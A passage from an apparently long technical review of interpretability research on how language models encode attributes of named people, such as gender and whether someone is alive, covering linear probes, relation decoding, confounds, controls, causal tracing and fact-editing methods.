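where the last coordinate is free for the question. The vector for a question about relation 2, being alive, is (0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2). Attention adds the two vectors, giving (1, 1 | −1, 1 | 2).

The MLP now has to keep block 2 and erase block 1. For block ℓ and question j, it computes g = 2·|ℓ − j| and replaces each entry v of the block with

max(0, v − g) − max(0, −v − g)

In block 2, g is 0, so the entries stay at −1 and 1. In block 1, g is 2, which makes both terms zero for any entry of +1 or −1, so the block's entries all become 0. The sum of the blocks is therefore (−1, 1), the code for "dead".

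For R relations and N people, this construction needs vectors of length

d = 6 · R · log₂(N) + 1

Seven relations require 505 numbers for 4,096 people and only about 840 for a million. The proof covers a hard case, in which no two people share a value for a relation. A single coordinate could be enough for an attribute such as gender, which has two common values.

Training produces similar solutions. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer networks on random facts about 4,096 subjects, a linear map could recover nearly every attribute from the subject vectors, if the vectors were long enough. The networks also needed shorter vectors than the construction, learning 16 relations with vectors of length 128 where the formula gives 1,153. In another test, the researchers made up new facts and changed only a trained network's subject vectors to encode them. The network answered many questions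 about the new facts without further training, so its MLP had learned to select attributes instead of storing particular facts.

The networks' mistakes also fit the theory. With vectors of length 48, too short for 16 relations, 84% of the errors gave a different attribute of the right subject, like answering "woman" when asked whether Goldman is alive. If the errors were random, 0.37% would be of this kind.

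The evidence from real language models is weaker. We would expect linear probes to succeed if names were sums of attributes, but their success doesn't show that the model selects attributes in this way. The theory also puts the sum in the input embedding, but a real model must first combine the tokens of a name. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that the early and middle layers look up a person's attributes and that the sum describes the result of this lookup. On this view, the theory explains the form attributes take in the middle layers but not how they get there.

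### Decoding with the model's own computation

A trained probe may find a pattern that the model never uses. An earlier method avoids this problem by deriving the map from the model itself. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, treat everything between the name's vector s at some layer and the model's final vector as one function F. For a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", F turns the vector for Miles Davis into a vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". F is complicated, but they approximate it with a linear map:

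F(s) ≈ β · W · s + b

W measures how small changes in s change F(s), averaged over eight example subjects. The constant b makes the approximation fit those examples, and β corrects for slopes that come out too small. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, β was 2.25. The approximation counts as faithful for a new subject if it gives the same top token as the full model.

Almost half of the 47 relations had a faithfulness above 60%, but the method failed for some facts that GPT-J reproduced accurately. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, yet no linear method reached 6% on that relation. Hernandez and colleagues also used W in reverse to calculate the change to a name's vector that would make the model give another answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. These edits worked 81% of the time on average, which is much stronger evidence that the model uses the information than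 a probe score would be.

Four of the 47 relations concern gender, but none is about known individuals. Their subjects are names, occupations, character traits and university degrees, and Hernandez and colleagues class all four as tests of bias. The datasets are small. The one for names and gender has 19 examples. They used eight to build the map, and GPT-J answered the other 11 correctly.

The follow-up by Rohweder and colleagues shows why a good score for gender should be interpreted carefully. They asked whether linear decoding works best for attributes that the model readily associates with a name. Using the neutral prompt "[name] is known for", they built a similar map for each type of subject, such as people or countries, that wasn't specific to any relation. They then checked how highly this map ranked the model's answers to specific questions. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this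 ranking predicted faithfulness well (a rank correlation of 0.74). The correlation was weaker but still positive in each of the other six models.

Faithfulness for gender was 29 percentage points higher than the ranking predicted, the largest positive exception. Rohweder and colleagues point out that no name is mainly known for its gender, but that with only two possible answers, a map can be right without the attribute being prominent. Relations with hundreds of possible answers had the opposite problem, with faithfulness of only 7.5% for a person's father.

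Some of their other findings also apply to probes. A surname can bring up associations with the wrong person. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top associations included "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel better. If the vector at "Sobel" mostly represents the rabbi, a probe for being alive may predict whether the rabbi, not the actor, is alive. Scoring only the first token can also make a method look more accurate than it is. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to where they studied was "University", which doesn't identify the university. Gender and being alive largely avoid this problem because their answers are single words with different first tokens.

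### Decoding the year of death

Being alive depends on time, and time is one of the best-studied attributes. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained probes to predict the year of death of 37,539 historical figures, from about 1000 BC to AD 2000. Their probes are weighted sums of the vector's entries, with a penalty on large weights. The score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

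where y is the true year, ŷ the predicted year and ȳ the average year. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

In Llama-2 and Pythia models of different sizes, R² rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. At 60% of depth, it was 0.785 in Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, 0.804 with 13 billion and 0.835 with 70 billion. Asking for the relevant fact before giving the name made little difference across the datasets. This suggests that the models add such facts to a name whether or not the text calls for them.

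In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reanalysed the same figures and added a score for layer 0, which the original curves lack. The best layers below are layer 28 of 32 in Pythia and layer 24 of 32 in Llama-2.

| Vector used for the probe | R², Pythia-2.8B | R², Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Last name token, layer 0 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Average of the name's input embeddings | 0.52 | 0.52 |
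| Last name token, best layer | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The middle row averages the embeddings of all the name's tokens, without any processing by the layers. This gives 45–50% of the improvement between layer 0 and the best layer, so a good part of the rise might come from combining the name's tokens. The rest requires something more, such as recognising the person. Fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which Barenholtz matched to the right people in advance, did about as well as Llama-2-7B on the figures they covered (0.80 and 0.82).

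These probes are too imprecise to show whether someone is alive. They mostly place people in the right century, but within a century their predictions barely follow the true order (correlation of at most 0.12). The median error was 95 years for Llama-2-7B and 133 for Pythia. Such a probe can separate Cleopatra from Carl Sagan, who died in 1996, but not Sagan from a living person of his generation. Everyone in the dataset is dead, so the probes were never trained or tested on that distinction.

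The results of the two studies seem to conflict on whether the models have a continuous timeline. When Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without people from one century and tested them on that century, the error hardly changed. In Llama-2-7B it rose from 0.129 to 0.133, on a measure where random guessing gives 0.5. Barenholtz instead split the figures by year of death into five equal groups and left out one at a time, and R² in the same model fell from 0.78 to 0.19. The different gaps in the training data explain at least part of the difference. A probe trained on the 16th and 18th centuries can place the 17th between them, but the earliest of the five groups spans more than 2,000 years and has training data on only one side. A probe for being alive has a similar problem if it has to generalise to people younger than any in its training data.

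### Do attributes share directions in the middle layers?

Two attributes that are decodable at the same layer may have overlapping directions. A linear probe for each attribute has a weight vector, and the cosine between the two vectors measures how similar their directions are. Moving the residual stream along one vector changes the other probe's score unless the cosine is zero. At a cosine of 0.6, for example, a change meant for one attribute also shifts the other probe's score.

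Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, followed this overlap through the 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B. They studied 50 chemical elements rather than people, with attributes such as atomic number, group and period. They took the vectors at the last token of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer. The overlap was high in the first layers, where prompts with similar wording have similar vectors. It then fell, rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the end. Lei and Cooper conclude that the model represents related attributes together in the middle layers and separates them later.

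Another explanation is that the attributes themselves are correlated. Atomic number and atomic mass increase together, so probes for the two would learn similar weights even if the model represented them separately. Probes for being alive and century of birth would also learn similar weights, unless researchers compared people born in the same decades. Gender should be less affected, although famous people from earlier centuries are more often men.

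Lei and Cooper also tested whether an attribute can be decoded when the prompt asks about a different one. They trained probes to predict an element's group from prompts about its atomic number. Up to the middle layers, these probes worked as well as probes on prompts that asked about the group, but in later layers they did much worse. This result may not apply at a name that comes before the question, because the activations there can't depend on which attribute the question asks about.

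### When does a rising curve mean new information?

A probe's score can rise between two layers for several reasons. Attention may have brought in the first name, which is new information at that position. An MLP may have responded to the person's name by adding a stored fact about them. Or the attribute may already have been there in a form that a linear probe couldn't decode.

Suppose that after layer 10, two coordinates (x, y) of the stream encode whether someone is alive. For dead people they are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and for living people (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with all four equally common. No weighted sum with a threshold can classify more than three of the four cases correctly, so a linear probe reaches at most 75%. In layer 11, the MLP computes

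z = |x + y| − |x − y|

which is 2 for every dead person and −2 for every living one. The probe's accuracy jumps to 100%, although the vector after layer 10 already separated the two groups perfectly. Only the format has changed.

A layer can also make an attribute easier to decode without adding any information about it. Ravfogel and colleagues had fewer than 700 people to train on, and the vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries. With so little data, a probe finds a strong direction more reliably than a weak one. If a layer doubles the size of the "dead" component and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, the probe's score may rise.

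Falling scores are just as hard to interpret. In GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues' map for the sport an athlete plays was faithful from layer 7 to 17, but its faithfulness then collapsed. They suggest that the later layers erase facts about the subject to make room for predicting the next word. When they removed the words between the name and the answer, so that "basketball" came straight after "LeBron James", faithfulness kept improving in the later layers.

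But in the first case, the name's vector may still encode the fact. The map depends on how changes to that vector affect the answer, so it stops working after the read-out even if the sport is still there. The trained probes of Ravfogel and colleagues don't depend on this effect, and their curves stay high in the upper layers. The comparison is only suggestive because the models differ.

Ravfogel and colleagues give an example in which a probe's accuracy falls across a layer without affecting the model's ability to complete facts. They trained a one-layer language model on sentences about the people and other subjects in their data until it completed 99.4% of the facts correctly. For people, a probe on the name had a Hits@1 of 0.85 before the layer and 0.57 after it. The model's only attention step reads the name vectors before the layer changes them, so the model never uses the lower-scoring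 vectors to complete a fact. At the name itself, the layer adapts the vector to predicting the next word of the sentence.

Lei and Cooper found that the next word has the same influence in larger models. In the later layers, probes did much worse on prompts phrased as questions, where the next word is often "The", than on unfinished sentences where the answer comes next.

Repeating the profile with a nonlinear probe can reveal a change of format. In the example with x and y, such a probe would already reach 100% after layer 10, so the jump at layer 11 would disappear. Gurnee and Tegmark compared the two kinds of probe for year of death, but they report results only at 60% of depth, where the linear curve has already levelled off and the nonlinear probes changed R² by no more than 0.014. The comparison would be more useful in the first few layers, where the linear scores are still rising.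 Even there, a strong nonlinear score would be ambiguous, because the probe might have computed the attribute from other information in the vector, rather than decoding an attribute the model had already represented.

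## What else could a gender or alive probe be detecting?

A probe for gender or being alive can score well by detecting something correlated with the attribute. For gender, that might be a feminine first name, and for being alive, it might be when the person was born. Similarly, the ice hockey neuron appeared to respond to anything Canadian.

### Four kinds of gender

In a passage about a named person, "gender" can mean at least four things:

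| Property | Example | Where it can mislead a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded gender | Female for the novelist George Eliot | The database may be wrong |
| Gender suggested by the name | "George" is usually a man's name | George Eliot was a woman, and Evelyn Waugh was a man |
| Lexical gender of a word | "King" and "widow" have a gender as part of their meaning | "The king's daughter" before a woman's name |
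| Stereotype of an occupation | "Nurse" suggests a woman | A male nurse |

If 95% of the people in a dataset have names typical of their gender, a probe that detects only the name scores 95%. To check for this, a researcher could train a probe on people with typical names and test it on people with atypical ones, such as George Eliot and Evelyn Waugh. If the probe classifies Eliot as a man, it is relying on her name.

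### Factual and stereotypical gender share components

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, tested whether models handle word meanings and stereotypes with separate components. Each of their prompts combines a cue with a gendered word for the model to predict. In a factual prompt, such as "The sister is nice, isn't", the meaning of the cue makes "she" correct, while in a stereotypical prompt, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't", only a stereotype favours "she". They also count prompts with pronouns and 20 common first names as factual, though they note that names can mislead. No prompt is about a known individual, so "factual gender" here is not a fact about a person.

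They used about 7,000 of these prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B. For each type of prompt, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between components that preserves at least 80% of the model's behaviour. They scored the connection from component u to component v as

(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) · Σ_k ∂L/∂z_v

Here z_u is u's output on the original prompt, and z′_u is its output on a prompt with the gender swapped, such as "brother" for "sister". The rest is the slope of the loss L with respect to v's input, averaged over m = 5 steps between the two prompts. A large score means that changing what u passes to v should change the answer.

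They then tested each circuit on the other prompts. These are the results for Llama when it had to name a gender, as in "The nurse identifies as". A score of 1 means the circuit fully recovers the model's behaviour.

| Cue in the prompt | Circuit for pronouns | Circuit for names | Circuit for gendered nouns | Circuit for stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Name | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
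| Gendered noun | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Stereotype | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The stereotype circuit does slightly better on the factual prompts than the circuits for those prompts do, while the circuit for names recovers only about half of the behaviour on stereotypes. But the circuits may differ in size, and a larger circuit would tend to do better on everything.

Veloso and Schütze did not find separate layers for factual and stereotypical gender. The connections shared by all the tasks mostly involve attention in Llama's middle layers, but mostly link MLPs in OLMo's middle layers. Their examples of shared neurons are in layers 23 to 30 of Llama and 28 to 31 of OLMo. Each model has 32 layers, numbered from 0. The output weights of one neuron in layer 29 of OLMo separate "she" and "her" from "he" and "his". This neuron is among the important ones for choosing a pronoun after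 a name, a gendered noun or a stereotype.

Which neurons matter most depends more on the word the model has to produce than on whether the cue is a gendered noun or a stereotype. In Llama, 70 of the top 100 neurons for predicting a pronoun were the same for gendered nouns such as "sister" and stereotyped nouns such as "nurse". Only 11 were the same for predicting a pronoun and predicting a word such as "female", even when the cue was a gendered noun in both cases.

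The researchers used Dai and colleagues' attribution method to find the neurons that mattered most when the model named a gender from a stereotype, then tested those neurons by setting them to zero. The table gives the expected word's share of the total probability of three candidate words (expected, opposite and neutral) and how often the model preferred the expected word.

| Neurons set to zero | Share, stereotypical | Share, factual | Preferred, stereotypical | Preferred, factual |
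|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 67.7% | 91.5% | 78.8% | 100% |
| Llama, 10 | 63.6% | 90.1% | 77.5% | 98.9% |
| Llama, 50 | 47.0% | 79.9% | 52.5% | 89.6% |
| OLMo, none | 63.7% | 90.1% | 77.5% | 98.9% |
| OLMo, 10 | 56.3% | 85.5% | 65.0% | 97.3% |
| OLMo, 50 | 56.3% | 82.8% | 66.3% | 93.4% |

Factual gender seems to be affected less, partly because it starts close to 100%. In Llama, the gap in probability between the masculine and feminine words shrank by similar proportions, 66% for stereotypical prompts and 59% for factual ones. When the researchers set 50 neurons in OLMo to their average instead of zero, factual gender was affected more. The expected word's share fell from 90.1% to 57.5% on factual prompts and from 63.7% to 49.8% on stereotypical ones.

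Zeroing 50 random neurons in Llama had no measurable effect, and zeroing neurons that mattered only for stereotypes didn't change any of the model's preferences. So the neurons with a large effect on stereotypes are mostly ones the model also uses for factual gender. A researcher who measured only stereotypes might think that zeroing these neurons had only removed a bias, when it had also damaged the model's ability to handle words like "sister".

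### One direction for pronouns and occupations

The overlap also exists at the name, before the model produces a gendered word. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) traced two predictions back to a first name in GPT-Neo-1.3B, a 24-layer model. Their method, observable propagation, starts with a difference between output scores, such as the score for "she" minus the score for "he". This difference can be written as n · y, where y contains the scores of all tokens and n is 1 for "she", −1 for "he" and 0 for everything else. If part of the model computes y = W · x from an earlier vector x, then

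n · (W · x) = (Wᵀ · n) · x

so Wᵀ · n is the direction in x that determines the difference. The same step works for an attention head if its attention weights are held fixed. For an MLP, Dunefsky and Cohan use a linear approximation. The method therefore finds a direction from the model's weights, whereas a probe needs many labelled examples.

The pronoun direction closely matched a direction for occupations, which measures how much the model favours "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" over "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor" in prompts such as "My friend Jane is an excellent". The two directions had a cosine of 0.966 along paths from the name that begin with the same two attention heads, in layers 6 and 9, and 0.977 along paths that also include the MLP in layer 1.

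Across 600 test prompts, the name's score along the occupation direction explained 88% of the variation in the model's preference between the two groups of occupations. In ordinary text, women's names had the highest scores along this direction, and words such as "husband" and "brother" had some of the lowest. The researchers chose the paths using a single pair of prompts, and some similarity is likely when two paths share attention heads. Still, a cosine this close to 1 suggests the model uses nearly the same gender information for both predictions.

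If most nurses in a probe's training data are women, a gender probe can rely on stereotypes about occupations, and an occupation probe can succeed by detecting gender. Using equal numbers of men and women within each occupation would remove both shortcuts.

### Decodable gender that doesn't affect the output

Van Koevering and Field (2026) found in *It's How You Ask* that a name's gender can be decodable without affecting a model's writing. They collected requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in a style more common among women or among men. The feminine style had more hedges, for example. They then added "Sign off as" and one of 20 common first names.

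In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, a probe for the name's gender peaked at 0.717 accuracy at layer 5, and a probe for writing style reached 0.988 at the same layer. The name's gender had almost no effect on the length, complexity or style of the responses, but the writing style did affect them. The study's results on outputs come from GPT-4 unless stated otherwise, so the probe scores and the response results probably come from different models.

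The probe that scored 0.717 used the average activation over the whole prompt, so the figure doesn't measure how well gender can be decoded at a name. With only 20 names, a probe could also memorise which ones are women's. Both probes were at chance at layer 0, even though the two writing styles use different words and an average of the embeddings should reflect this. The probes may therefore have missed information that was already present.

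Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found a similar gap in Mistral-7B for age, education, income, race, religion and politics, but did not study gender. Robbani compared the real survey answers of 169 groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, with the model's internal vectors for those groups. At some attention heads, groups with similar opinions tended to have similar vectors (a correlation of up to 0.63). A probe on one head came 21–31% closer to the real answers than the model's own predictions did. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed those predictions by less than 2% of their error.

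Much of the probe's advantage did not come from information about how groups differ. A baseline that ignored the group and averaged other groups' answers to the same question outperformed the probe. Whether identity affected the output also had little to do with how accurately the vectors reflected real opinions. The effect was clearest for race combined with political ideology, one of the least accurate cases.

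Neither study shows that models ignore gender in general. A name strongly affected pronouns and occupations in GPT-Neo, so researchers have to test for each task whether the model uses an attribute.

### Correlates of being alive

The most obvious confound for an alive probe is when a person was born. In an invented sample of 200 living and 200 dead people, a probe detects only the period of birth and predicts whichever status is more common among people born in that period.

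| Born | Dead | Alive | Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1919 | 100 | 0 | dead | 100 |
| 1930–1939 | 70 | 30 | dead | 70 |
| 1950–1959 | 30 | 70 | alive | 70 |
| 1980–1989 | 0 | 100 | alive | 100 |

The probe is right for 340 of 400 people, an accuracy of 85%, without any information about whether a particular person has died.

A name can reveal someone's period even without a language model. Barenholtz predicted the year of death of historical figures from GloVe vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context, and obtained an R² of 0.50. Nearly all of this came from separating three broad eras, and the differences within eras gave an R² of only 0.04.

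The text before a name can also reveal whether the person is alive. Biographies usually use "was" for the dead and "is" for the living. Other clues are a year of death, the phrase "the late", and a mention of the person's widow or estate. The Wikidata passages from the 2023 neuron study are long enough to contain many such clues.

*Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct directly for whether a person is alive, using the last token of the prompt rather than the name. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the prompt was "Tell me something about" followed by a name. It levelled off at about 85% when the prompt was "You are" followed by the name, which made the model play the person. The wording of a prompt can thus affect how well the attribute can be decoded. The near-perfect score could also come from detecting birth period, because the study's 100 historical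 figures all died between 1890 and 1993, and most were probably born too early to be alive now.

In a second test, Bai and colleagues added a year to the prompt, up to 30 years before or after the person's death, and trained probes to predict whether the person was alive in that year. This design is better in one respect because each person appears with both labels. The probes did worse for years closer to the death, and the researchers conclude that the model does not represent the year of death precisely. But a probe that used only the stated year would also do worse for years closer to the death. If the deaths were spread evenly between 1890 and 1993, predicting "alive" before the best cut-off year and "dead" after it would be right 51% of the time when the stated year was one year from the death, and 79% of the time when it was 30 years away.

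### Alive as of when?

As with the 2023 passages, Wikidata labels can include deaths that happened after the model's training data ends. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) took from Wikidata the death of the computer scientist Tony Hoare on 5 March 2026. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives December 2023 as the end of Llama 3.1's training data.

Using each person's status at the training cutoff solves only part of the problem, because the cutoff is imprecise. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that the real cutoff can be a few months later than the one the developer states. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several models with more than one partial cutoff, possibly from different stages of training. Leaving out people who died close to the stated date is safer.

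A model may not have a consistent present date either. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models on 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host city of the latest Summer Olympics. No model's answers pointed to a single year.

### Facts stated in the text

Even if a probe detects death itself and not a correlate, the information may come from the passage rather than from the model's training. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 lists of eight fictional characters. Each character's description implied one of 15 traits, such as bravery or patience. At layer 45 of 64, a probe identified each character's trait almost perfectly from the model's activations at the full stops in the description. The characters were invented, so the model must have inferred their traits from the text.

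The previous character's trait was also decodable from the next character's description, but along different directions. Bogdan and Lindsey call these two sets of directions the current-entity and prior-entity slots. In a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the vectors at Bob's tokens also encode that Alice is tall.

The model used the two slots differently. When the model was asked whether anyone on the list was tall, replacing the vectors at Alice's tokens changed its answer, but replacing those at Bob's had almost no effect. The model did use the prior-entity slot to answer questions about neighbouring characters, such as who came after Alice.

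If a passage mentions a husband's death just before his wife's name, an alive probe might also detect "dead" at her name, even though the information is about him. Bogdan and Lindsey did not study the attribute of being alive or facts about real people, so this remains to be tested.

### Which controls help?

Shuffling the training labels is a common control, but it can't rule out correlates. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), three-class probes had accuracies of 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and about 0.33 with shuffled ones, so their accuracy depended on the real labels. But shuffling also breaks the link between the alive label and period of birth. The period-only probe above would therefore pass this test, because its accuracy would fall from 85% to about 50%.

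Hewitt and Liang introduced a related control in 2019 that gives every word a fixed random label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that selectivity helps to show whether a probe has merely memorised words. It doesn't help when none of the test people were in the training data, because the probe can't predict their random labels. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), control probes tested on new word sequences did worse than always predicting the average, so the selectivity was higher than the real probe's own score.

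A better option is to shuffle labels only among people born in the same period. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for steps in a chain of reasoning, shuffling labels only among states at the same position. In the invented sample, the number of living and dead people in each period would stay the same. A control probe could still reach about 85%, which would show that the original probe predicted no better than birth period alone.

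Researchers also need a baseline that doesn't use the model's activations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained the same type of classifier on short sequences of letters from the text. Applying this baseline to names alone would show how much endings such as "-ova", or old-fashioned first names, reveal about a person's gender or period.

### A cleaner experiment for being alive

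These controls can be combined in one experiment on Llama 3.1 8B:

1. Collect 1,000 pairs of people with the same birth year, gender and occupation, and similar fame. One died before 2021, and the other was still alive at the end of 2024.
2. Put each name after a neutral prompt such as "Name:", with no verb, date or biography. Gurnee and Tegmark likewise ran names alone or after a short prompt.
3. Train a probe at the last name token for each layer. Keep both members of a pair on the same side of the split, and put no surname on both sides. With 200 pairs for testing, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%.
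4. Train the same classifier on the letters of the name and on the average of its input embeddings.
5. Make up names by combining the first name of one dead test person with the surname of another, and do the same for the living. Exclude any combination that belongs to a known person.
6. Test the probe on people who died in 2025 or later, each matched with a living person. The training data can't contain these deaths, so the probe should treat the two groups alike.

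| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy near 50% at every layer, although the model answers "Alive or dead?" correctly | The attribute is not linearly decodable at the last name token. The model may work it out later |
| Above 50%, but no better than the letters or embeddings | The probe detects the style of the name |
| Better than both baselines, but also separates the made-up names | The layers combine clues from the parts of the name without recognising the person |
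| Better than both baselines, but only for real people | The model recognises the person, and its state at the name distinguishes dead people from living ones of the same age |
| Classes people who died in 2025 or later as dead more often than their living matches | The probe partly detects something that precedes death, such as illness or retirement |

If the probe worked only for real people, that would be the best evidence that the model has stored information about a person's death. The probe might still be detecting the year of death, so this result would not establish that the model has a separate feature for being alive.

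Researchers could then test the trained probe on the names of fictional people, each preceded by a sentence stating whether the person has died. If the probe classifies them correctly, the model represents deaths stated in the text and deaths learned in training similarly at the name. If it fails but a new probe trained on the fictional people succeeds, the model represents the two differently there.

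## Which layers build the attribute at the name?

A probe shows at which layer an attribute becomes easy to decode, but not which layers the model needs to compute it. To find those layers, researchers have intervened while the model processes the name, testing facts such as an athlete's sport or a politician's mother tongue. None of their experiments isolates gender or being alive. Layer numbers below start from 0 unless stated otherwise.

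### Restoring one state at a time

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that needs only one prompt. Take "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a good model continues with "Seattle". The researcher runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves its states.
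2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer.
3. In the restoration run, the researcher adds the noise again but puts back one saved state, at one layer and position.

Let P be the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, P\* its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*(ℓ, i) its probability when the researcher restores the state after layer ℓ at position i. Then

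total effect = P − P\*

indirect effect = P\*(ℓ, i) − P\*

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completed correctly. The noise cut the probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring only the state at the last name token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring states at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

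A restored state contains everything earlier layers have added, so the peak at layer 15 doesn't mean layer 15 computed the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of the MLPs and of attention separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last name token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6.

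In another test, they restored a state at the last name token but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that the MLPs between these layers turn an early representation of the name into one the model can use to answer.

An earlier name token sometimes matters more than the last one. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the state at "Mitsubishi" mattered, but not the one at "Electric". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the answer seemed to depend mainly on "Madame". The model may have predicted a French city from the French title without identifying the person.

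### Facts can be edited in other layers

If the middle MLP layers store facts, changing their weights should change the facts. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME, which edits the output matrix W of one MLP layer:

W_new = W + Λ · (C⁻¹ · k)ᵀ

Here k contains the layer's neuron activations at the last name token, and C describes which activations tend to occur together in ordinary text. The vector Λ is chosen so that W_new · k equals an output that makes the model give the new answer. The edit has little effect on names with different activations. On average, edits worked best at the last name token and in the middle layers, which seemed to confirm the tracing results.

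Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that this agreement breaks down for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, measured the tracing effect at several of its 28 layers, and applied ROME at the same layers. Their measure of success was

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93/0.98 = 0.95. If facts were easiest to edit where tracing locates them, a strong tracing effect at a layer should predict a high rewrite score there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

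The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation probably came from that one layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

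*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that later studies found the same weak relationship in other models. The best layer can also vary widely between facts. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that the layer of Llama 3.1 8B at which an edit made in English best fitted Hindi ranged from 4 to 24 across 82 facts.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit at another layer can override what those layers have added. They conclude that causal tracing measures something different from editing, not that it is wrong. Tracing shows which states carry the fact, and editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer, so a successful edit at layer 6 is poor evidence that the model built the attribute there.

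### How stable is the traced layer?

Tracing has problems of its own, even as a way of finding where states carry a fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower with three prompts:

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

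The first and third prompts are identical up to the end of the name. Since the model can only attend backwards, its clean states at "Tower" are identical too. The four-layer difference must therefore come from processing at later positions or from the random noise, not from how the model builds the representation of the name.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. Instead of adding noise, they swapped the name for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, and the clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped names. Restoring several layers together also gave sharper peaks than restoring each separately and adding up the effects.

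Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model by giving it inputs unlike those it normally processes. Noise also hides what kind of thing the name refers to, while swapping one landmark's name for another's preserves this. Part of the peak may therefore come from restoring the information that the name refers to a landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda write that researchers now seldom use the noise method, partly because the result is sensitive to the amount of noise.

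The importance of the last name token has replicated more consistently than that of any particular layer. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found the strongest effects at that token in GPT-J, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, although it studied general rules rather than facts about people. In GPT-J, the effects peaked at layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions of rules, but at layers 13–15 for specific instances of them. Further training can also move the peak, which *Moir* (2026) found at layer 8 in the base version of Qwen3 and at layer 14 after instruction tuning.

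### How a name becomes a sport

*Fact Finding* (2023), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studied how Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model, recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. The team chose 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. In each prompt, they stated that Tiger Woods plays golf and then asked about another athlete.

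The team built a probe from the model's own weights rather than training one. They combined the weights of the attention head that mainly carries the sport to the answer with the unembedding rows for the three sports. The probe therefore tests whether the sport is present in a form the model can use. It was right for about 90% of the athletes at layer 6. Accuracy had largely levelled off by layer 8 and was 98% at layer 16, where the head reads the name.

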